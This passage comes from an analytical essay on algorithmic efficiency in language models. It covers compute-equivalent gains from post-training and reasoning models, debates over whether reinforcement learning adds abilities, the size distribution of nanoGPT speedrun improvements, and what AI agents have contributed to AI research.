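Renting the machine for 1.65 hours at $24 an hour costs about $40, which makes the total cost reduction since 2019 nearly 1,100-fold. The rental terms affect the cost as much as some of the inventions do. According to nanochat's documentation, a two-hour run that normally costs $48 can cost about $15 on spare capacity that the cloud provider may take back at any time.

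These speed-ups come from actual runs, unlike most of Byrnes's factors. On a log scale, the new training text, Nvidia's ClimbMix corpus, accounts for about half of the 1.84-fold gain since January, and tuning by AI agents for a third. Karpathy had tried three other well-known corpora, but all made the results worse. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, the agents' first record came from about 20 changes, which they found by trying some 700 on a model half as deep.

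Even so, the effect of each record's main change is hard to isolate, because some records also changed the model's depth or the length of training, and the scores are noisy. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times with identical settings, the average score was just above GPT-2's, but three runs fell below it.

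## Gains made after pre-training

After pre-training, a language model continues any text a user gives it. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, since web pages contain both. Developers turn this base model into a useful assistant through post-training, which the experiments in the previous sections mostly leave out.

Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used both methods for InstructGPT.

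In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the human judges. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

A model can also reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Users first got models to do this by asking, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Finally, developers can give a model tools, such as a search engine, or run it inside a scaffold, a program that divides up a task, stores notes and passes results from one call of the model to the next.

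### Gains on chosen tests up to 2023

Davidson and colleagues converted published results for such techniques into compute-equivalent gains, without running experiments themselves. In each source they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and submitted the one that a verifier model rated highest. It beat the 175-billion-parameter version without a verifier, so the gain was at least 26-fold.

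When they found no such pair, they estimated the gain from a trend. In one case, using 200 times the pre-training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, while training the verifier on feedback about each step raised it by 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the feedback had the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Test | Gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
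|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web browser) | Answering questions | over 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Reasoning | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Verifier | School mathematics | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS (agent scaffold) | Programming | over 10 | none | 80× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Mathematics | over 67 | 10% | 1× |
| Same | Science and technology | 5 | 10% | 1× |
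| InstructGPT | Human preference | over 3,900 | 0.3% | 1× |
| Same | Many language tests | none | 0.3% | 1× |

Epoch AI's newsletter gives the usual range as 5 to 30 times per technique. That range covers gains on tests where the technique helped, so it doesn't measure general improvement in the model. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest gain they found on each benchmark, and inventors tend to publish the tests that suit their techniques. Gains also vary enormously between tests. When the model fine-tuned on scientific text submits the most common of its many answers, a fitted curve gives a gain of 1.2 million times on one mathematics test and 12 times on the science part of MMLU. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these values implausible.

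A weak baseline can inflate the gain as well. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute appear less helpful than it should have been, and so made the technique appear more valuable. Davidson and colleagues also tested another family of models, using tests that were mostly less mathematical, and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of the eight tests. The eighth gave a meaningless result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

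We can't simply multiply the gains from different techniques either. On mathematics, multiplying the gains from cleaned text, a verifier and chain-of-thought prompting gives a total equal to nearly 16,000 times the compute, but all three help with the same problems. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is much lower. They had little data to test this, though six techniques used together in AlphaCode, a programming system, had a combined gain equal to only about 6 times the compute.

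The paper's figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of a gain of 30 from instruction tuning and a gain of 130 from RLHF. No model in the comparison was close to 3,900 times larger than another. The test also measured how well models satisfied human preferences, which is what RLHF trains them to do, so the figure is weak evidence of gains in other abilities.

### Early reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute would match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on.

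They repeated this for two competition mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME, and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could roughly separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. Each contributed about half of the gain on a log scale, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2. The half attributed to training includes some effect of longer output, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. Ho and Berg also had to assume that the two models differed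 only in reasoning training.

Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens per answer by another 10 to 20. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a model pre-trained with 3.2 times the compute would cost only about 1.8 times as much per token. Longer reasoning is therefore a cheap way to do better on a few hard questions, but it becomes expensive when used for millions of ordinary ones.

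Ho and Berg found no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. Reasoning models did little better on GeoBench, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Reasoning training works best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and most benchmarks are of this kind, so the proportion of real work with little or no gain may well be higher than 10%.

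The tenfold estimate could also be too low. The newer GPT models used for the curve had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve probably overstates the effect of compute and understates how much compute it would take to match o1. Tenfold is best treated as an order of magnitude for a few tests, because the models are so few and the pairings so uncertain.

### Faster progress since 2024

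If reasoning models were such a large improvement, their arrival should show in the overall trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Three measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

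The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

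This is good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another. The speed-up also began about five months before OpenAI released its first version of o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to April of that year, when the pace on the index rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

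### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

Pre-training has well-studied scaling laws, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable until recently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to measure how performance rises with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They fitted this curve:

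R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average proportion of correct attempts after training with compute C, and R₀ is the proportion at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A change to the method can raise the ceiling, speed up the approach to it, or both.

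| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise numbers in the final layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Newer loss functions (GSPO or CISPO) | Higher | – |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger base model | Much higher | Passes the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |
| Less idle time for the chips | About the same | Much faster |

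Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of a change that raises the performance ceiling, because the gain depends on the target score. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 and have the same midpoint and exponent (B = 2), but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. Using the method with the higher ceiling is equivalent to having 1.3 times the compute for a target of 0.40, 2.3 times for 0.50 and 4.4 times for 0.515. For a target of 0.53, the gain is undefined because the other method can't reach that score with any amount of compute.

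A developer who compares methods only in short runs may also pick the wrong one, since longer attempts and larger batches look worse at first. The curves can help prevent this. One that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

But whether a change raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Using more precise numbers had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the original setup, but in ScaleRL it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. The differences in speed were often modest too. Going back to an older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stays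 the same, reaching 90% of the possible gain then takes about 16% more compute.

These results come from test problems similar to the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of such predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues also measured compute in GPU-hours, so the speedup they got from reducing idle time counts as systems efficiency.

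### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The ceiling depends heavily on the base model. To investigate how much reinforcement learning teaches a model and how much it brings out abilities the model already had, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

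Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but worse when each had many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning. They conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning, and that it made some problems harder for the models to solve.

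Both results can hold at once. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves them 50% and 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, while its pass@1024 drops from almost 100% to 50%.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is correct too. On that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.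 Programs that must pass a set of tests are also very hard to guess.

An overall decline can hide new abilities, according to replies from 2026. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable stopped being so. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This is better evidence of new abilities than the overall score, but zero successes in 256 attempts doesn't mean a problem is impossible for the base model. If its chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and it could succeed in the next 256 without any training.

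Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the change depends on the task, the training data and the base model. Training on mathematics raised one model's pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, but pass@1024 often fell on mathematics. They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 problems before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per problem (an average of 2.66, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all the base model's solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster search.

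A strategy's absence from 16 of the base model's solutions is weak evidence that the strategy is new, since a model that used it 3% of the time would still be more likely than not to omit it from all 16. Cheng and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has, so pass@k can't show whether the training added new ones.

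Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. This definition is clear but almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model assigns nearly every possible text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

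A practical definition of ability has to limit the number of attempts, so greater reliability can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this using problems with many steps. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can now solve the problem within a realistic number of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

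However, standard training reinforces the attempts that did better than others on the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a major obstacle to going beyond the base model, and it is the main reason to train a model on easier problems before hard ones.

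The evidence suggests that much of the gain from reinforcement learning so far has come from making existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues' stronger claim, that the base model limits what the trained model can do, now looks too general. *NeuReasoner* (2026) reports that questioning base models in a structured way, without further training, brought out strong reasoning on several kinds of task, but that trained reasoning models stayed ahead on decisions under uncertainty.

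An ability that shows up once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt. In programming, tests may do this, and a base model given many attempts can then compete with a post-trained one. In most other work, users need the first attempt to be reliable. The gain from post-training is real in either case, but it also depends on pre-training, so credit is hard to divide between the two, as it is between a method and the large computer it needs.

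### Why there is no good annual rate

Epoch AI concludes in its newsletter that there is too little data to establish a trend in post-training efficiency, because developers seldom publish their post-training compute. The best-known estimate, a threefold gain per year, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic calls it an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning. The usual estimate for pre-training is also threefold per year, but the match doesn't make either figure more credible.

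The missing data matters more as post-training grows. Khatri and colleagues cite a figure of 3.75% of pre-training compute for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If a developer started at 3.75% and made two tenfold increases, reinforcement learning would take 3.75 times as much compute as pre-training. If the resulting model matched one with 10 times its pre-training compute, the tenfold apparent gain would shrink to about 2.1 (10/4.75) once the reinforcement learning compute was counted.

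Pre-training compute alone is already a poor guide to some models. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's research list *AI software progress*.

Researchers also disagree about whether an annual rate would make sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* places RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. That is right for results that the old method could not reach, but too strong as a general rule, since people preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model over 100 times larger that had only instruction tuning. To measure an annual rate, researchers could apply the best post-training methods of successive years to the same base models, at several sizes, on tests chosen in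 advance. They would also have to count all the compute, including what the model uses to answer.

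## How unequal the innovations are, and what that means for finding new ones

Innovations vary widely in size, even within one category. On a log scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, while several other changes they tested saved less than a fifth of the compute. If most progress comes from rare, large innovations, a laboratory might gain a lot by having AI systems try thousands of ideas. If it comes from small ones, the benefit depends on how well their gains combine.

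### Heavy tails in multipliers and in logs

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few very large values make up much of the total. The usual example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a gain G exceeds some value g is:

P(G > g) = g^(−a), for g of at least 1

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. If a = 1, one innovation in 100 is worth more than a factor of 100, compared with one in 10,000 if a = 2.

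But gains multiply, so their logarithms add up to total progress. If G follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, which is not heavy-tailed. In samples of a few dozen values from an exponential distribution, the largest quarter makes up about 58% of the total on average. Some innovations can therefore have very large multipliers without a handful of them dominating progress. A handful would dominate only if the logarithms themselves were heavy-tailed.

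*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's account of frequent small gains (about 1.2 times), some twofold gains and rare tenfold ones. He doesn't give counts for each size, so we can't tell from his account which case applies. On a log scale, one tenfold gain equals 12.6 gains of 1.2 times. If a company found 20 small gains and four twofold gains for every tenfold one, the small gains would contribute 42% of its progress on that scale and the tenfold gain 26%.

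### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of individual gains comes from a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. Contestants start from the current record's code and may change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but not the data. The contest began with Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train.

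*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's code and log, lists 41 records up to October 2025, when training took 2.345 minutes. Without the effect of re-timing one record under new rules and software, the total speed-up is 19.7-fold. These were the five largest improvements:

| Record | Main change | Minutes | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalization inside attention and other known techniques | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 | 13% |
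| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 | 12% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with a much longer context | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 | 12% |
| 9 | Extra connections from the embeddings to later layers, and other changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 | 9% |
| 3 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 | 8% |

Five of the 40 improvements account for 54% of the total gain, measured in logs, while the median improvement was about 3%. The largest quarter of the improvements accounts for 73%, more than the 58% we would expect if their sizes followed an exponential distribution.

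Most of the extra inequality comes from gains shrinking over time, though it looks like a heavy tail. The five largest gains all came in the first six months. The largest quarter of improvements accounts for 59% of the gain among the first 20 and 54% among the last 20, both close to what an exponential distribution would give. The average gain fell from about 15% to 1.3% between the two groups, which suggests that contestants used up the easy improvements.

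Some records combine several changes, but *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* splits part of the progress in 2025 into 16 innovations and roughly estimates that each saved 0.5 to 4 seconds. The four largest account for half of the 28 seconds saved, so these innovations were, if anything, slightly more equal in size than an exponential distribution would predict.

Progress has continued since then. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026.

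| Date | Change | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Record 41, a variant of Muon | 140.7 s |
| January 2026 | Bigram hash embedding, which adds information about pairs of neighbouring tokens | 5.6 s saved |
| March 2026 | Record 77 | 85.8 s |
| May 2026 | Adjustable correction to attention | 81.2 s |
| June 2026 | Work by Recursive SI, which uses AI for AI research | 77.3 s (unconfirmed) |

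The January saving reported in *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) was between 4% and 6% of the training time. Half a second of it came from fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced. The five largest improvements in the first table still account for about 46% of the total gain up to May 2026.

A contestant who knew the literature well could make large gains without inventing anything. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count Muon among the contest's deep contributions because it came from original research. But records 5 and 12, which brought in techniques from other projects, each cut training time by a larger percentage than Muon did.

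### What counts as one innovation

The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters. Its baseline took 5.8 hours, and the next record took 29.3 minutes, nearly 12 times less. For that record, Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, scaled up the code from the smaller track, which contained about 20 records' worth of improvements. The record accounts for 93% of the second track's gain up to April 2025, measured on a log scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) notes that nearly all the other records on this track are modest, and takes this as support for a view in which a few great algorithms drive efficiency. The track is poor evidence for that view because its one large gain combined many smaller improvements.

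The Transformer was partly a bundle too. It combined attention, residual connections and layer normalization, which researchers had already used in other networks. If we split its 352-fold gain into four equal factors, each would be worth 4.3 and account for 18% of the reconstructed gain instead of 72%, which would remove most of the tail. But if the parts are worth much more together than apart, the split is artificial, and a researcher who found only one of them would have gained less than a quarter of the Transformer's benefit.

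The size of the gain from the switch also depends on later growth in compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, the switch was equivalent to using about 6 times the compute, so about two-thirds of the total gain, measured in logs, comes from their extrapolation to the scale of 2023. In 2017 it would have been hard to tell whether a sixfold gain would grow with compute.

Selection affects all of this evidence. Researchers rarely publish failures, the speedrun log includes only changes that beat the record, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. Some very large gains merely reflect a bad starting point. Cunningham and Shetty cite a 142-fold speed-up on one programming task, which an AI system achieved by replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard library.

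The speedrun also rewards some changes that probably won't help larger models. Jordan expects this of logit softcapping, which limits the size of the model's raw output scores. When the contestants scaled their October 2024 code up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test and cost 2.5 times less than Karpathy's baseline. On the small model, the same month's code was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than its baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that much, though not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model.

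### The best of many tries

Suppose a researcher tries n ideas and can use only the best one. If the gains follow a Pareto distribution, about n × g^(−a) of the ideas will exceed g. The best is typically near the value at which that number equals one:

n × g^(−a) = 1, so g = n^(1/a)

Making ten times as many tries therefore multiplies the best gain by 10^(1/a), which is 10 if a = 1 and 3.2 if a = 2. If the gains instead have an exponential tail, P(G > g) = e^(−g/s), the best gain from n tries is near s × ln n. Making ten times as many tries then adds 2.3s to the best gain, however many tries came before.

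| Distribution of gains | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Exponential, s = 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

The speedrun's gains are far from those in the top row. If their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, the averages correspond to an exponent a of about 7 for the first 20 improvements and 80 for the last 20. Ten times as many tries would then raise the best speed-up by a factor of about 1.4 in the early period and 1.03 in the later one. These figures are rough because they come only from successful changes.

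A researcher who can keep every improvement does much better than one who can keep only the best. If each try adds 1% on average and the gains multiply, 100 tries bring a 2.7-fold gain and 1,000 tries bring a gain of about 21,000-fold. Small changes to an architecture are closer to this case, although their gains overlap and eventually run out. Optimizers all do the same job, so they are closer to the case where a researcher can keep only the best.

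The economist Samuel Kortum built a theory of technological change on the first case in 1997. In his model, each attempt is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and a draw is useful only if it beats the best one so far. If the gains follow a Pareto distribution, steady percentage growth requires the total number of attempts to grow exponentially.

The simplest form of this model can't describe the speedrun. If every draw came independently from the same pool, the hundredth draw would have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance, so reaching 81 records would take about 10^35 draws. Contestants needed far fewer because each one built on the previous record.

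### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, offer a model in which improvements accumulate but some are out of reach for AI agents. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach all of them, while agents can reach only the share λ nearest the ground. The proportion of apples left on the tree is:

λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

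Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can reach.

Suppose agents can reach only half the apples but find those four times as fast as humans for the same money, so λ = 0.5, r_A = 4 and r_H = 1. If a laboratory spends 0.5 units on agents alone, 57% of the apples remain, compared with 61% if it spends the same on humans alone. At one unit the order reverses, with 51% remaining if it uses agents and 37% if it uses humans, because agents can never reach the other half. The laboratory does best by spending the first 0.27 units on agents and the rest on humans.

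In this model, a new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, after which progress returns to the pace that humans set. A stronger generation can find harder improvements and start another burst. Two agents are also worth less than two people, because they pursue the same improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-optimized algorithm, and in another passage about a month. They call the evidence for the longer estimate very loose.

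The model treats thinking as the only limit on research, although Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that experiments also need scarce compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant and so omits how much research a laboratory can get from a fixed number of chips. But the paper agrees that more workers cannot always replace better ones. Standard models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the paper finds this implausible.

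### More attempts or better ones

More attempts help most when large gains are common enough to find by luck, when a test that takes little compute can recognize them, and when improvements can be combined. They help less when many agents try the same idea. If the agents can't think of the best ideas, further attempts only bring them closer to the largest gain their own ideas can produce.

Good judgement about which ideas to test can substitute for many more tests. If log gains are exponentially distributed, doubling the typical log gain of the ideas tested improves the best one found as much as squaring the number tested. A researcher who tests 100 of these better ideas will typically find one as good as the best of 10,000 ordinary ones. Discarding only hopeless ideas helps less. If it makes the remaining ideas ten times as likely to work, it has the same effect as testing ten times as many.

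A small gain can take many attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students at Yale tried about two dozen kinds of change before they set the May 2026 record. About a third of their ideas failed after one training run. They ran most of the others eight times, because random variation between runs could hide a small improvement.

The change that worked removes from each attention output the part that repeats information the model already has about the current token. A fixed version missed the target loss in every run. The students then let training adjust the strength of the correction in each part of the network. This added only 36 parameters and cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. They think it succeeded because it added something new. An addition doesn't have to beat an existing component that contestants have tuned for months, as a replacement does.

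Their test also rejected ideas that might work in longer runs. Several optimizers failed because they rely on slow averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the run lasts about 1,450. One of these averages spans tens of thousands of steps. djdumpling suggests such methods might set a record on the longer track.

Architectures whose gains grow with compute can fail a small-scale test in the same way. Suppose a new design breaks even with the old one at 10^20 FLOP and its advantage grows as C^0.33, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply for the Transformer over the LSTM. At about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly the scale of the speedrun in late 2025, the new design would need nearly six times as much compute as the old one. At 10^25 FLOP, it would need about 1/45 as much. A system that tested a million ideas at the smaller scale would reject this one every time, so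 laboratories also need tests at several scales.

### What AI agents have found

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce known improvements. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the training script of one speedrun record and tries to reproduce the next improvement. The agent may also get a hint, which can range from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The benchmark tests implementation more than discovery, but implementation is valuable because so many of the largest records came from implementing known ideas.

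Agents have also improved on human work. Cunningham and Shetty found four recent speedrun records that contestants set with help from AI systems. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another combined two chip operations and saved about 0.9%. Outside the contest, they cite Google's AlphaEvolve, which sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, and TTT-Discover, which beat the best human versions of another chip program by more than 15%. These gains are larger, but each applies to one component rather than a whole training run.

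In Karpathy's nanochat experiment, only about 3% of the changes that agents tried succeeded, and those cut training time by roughly half a percent each on average. Cunningham and Shetty note that the changes included new random seeds, which should have no lasting value. Karpathy called the adjustments real, but not yet novel research. His result is a good example of small gains adding up, but weak evidence that more attempts would find a large one.

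Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger test in May 2026, using about 10,000 training runs on a version of the speedrun that compares optimizers. Its agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One model, Opus, repeatedly stopped working, while Codex kept going but could spend hours on the same few settings. These results are close to what the apple-picking model predicts, though the agents might have made more progress if they had been organized differently.

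The latest reported gain is larger. Wang (2026) reported in a June 2026 social-media post that work by Recursive SI cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. If confirmed, this 3% gain would be larger than 19 of the 20 improvements between records 21 and 41, although it may combine several changes. But METR (2026) warned in a July note that agents may find good solutions to textbook or toy problems without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms. The speedrun is highly optimized, so a record there is better evidence of that ability than success on a toy problem. It is also tiny, however, so the record doesn't show how agents would do on a large training run.

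## Which discoveries by AI systems would matter most

If AI systems take over more of AI research, the value of their discoveries will depend on how much compute developers have, because the gains from some discoveries change with scale. Limits on power or money might stop compute from growing, or it might keep growing about fivefold a year.

### Five kinds of discovery

The table compares five hypothetical discoveries, each about as large as a good past result of its kind. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 3,125.

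| Discovery | Gain if compute stays fixed | Gain after five years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Systems work that raises utilization from 40% to 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A better optimizer whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| An architecture worth a factor of 2 today, whose gain grows as C^0.33 | 2 | 28 |
| A better filter for training text | 2 | Probably less than 2 |
| A post-training advance like early reasoning models | About 10 on some tests | Unknown |

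Systems work suits AI agents because they can easily check that the new code gives the same answer as the old code in less time. But the gains soon reach a limit, because utilization can't exceed 100%. If agents can improve only one kind of calculation, and it accounts for half of a training run's cost, even eliminating that cost would only double overall efficiency. Faster code also lets a laboratory run more experiments of every other kind, a benefit not included in the table's 1.5.

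Recipe changes that help equally at every scale also take little compute to test, since a small model is enough, and they keep their full value when compute is fixed. But their gains are small. Fifty gains of 5% would multiply to more than 11-fold if they were independent. In Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, the effects of the refinements to the early Transformer overlapped, and all of them together gained less than threefold.

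A new architecture with a better scaling exponent would be the most valuable discovery if compute kept growing. It could also be very useful if compute stayed fixed at today's level, which is far above that of a small experiment. The hypothetical design described earlier, which developers would reject based on small tests, would immediately give a developer who already trains at 10^25 FLOP a gain of about 45-fold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, suspects that discoveries this useful at fixed compute are hard to make, because otherwise researchers would have made them already.

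Data curation may be the research area best suited to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that many past improvements in training corpora look like work that automated researchers could test directly, by training models on different data and comparing the results. The DataComp-LM experiments showed that small tests of data are also fairly informative. But filters help less as compute grows, and an agent that picks data by benchmark score may just find text that resembles the benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, whereas developers could keep producing new data for post-training.

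Much of that post-training data consists of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with a program that scores each attempt. AI systems could help write them. Ho suggests that better environments might even be enough to accelerate AI progress without larger training runs, though he doesn't know how far this could go. But post-training needs a capable base model. Ho notes that training in reasoning would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2.

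If compute is fixed, post-training and data look most promising because past gains were large and agents can test new ideas with little compute. If compute grows, a better architecture would matter most, but it is the discovery least likely to come from low-compute trial and error. Improvements to systems and training recipes are the most likely to succeed but the least likely to change overall progress much, unless they speed up research itself.

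### When discoveries speed up research

The table counts each discovery once, but a discovery may also help AI systems make the next one. Economists summarize this feedback with the return to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

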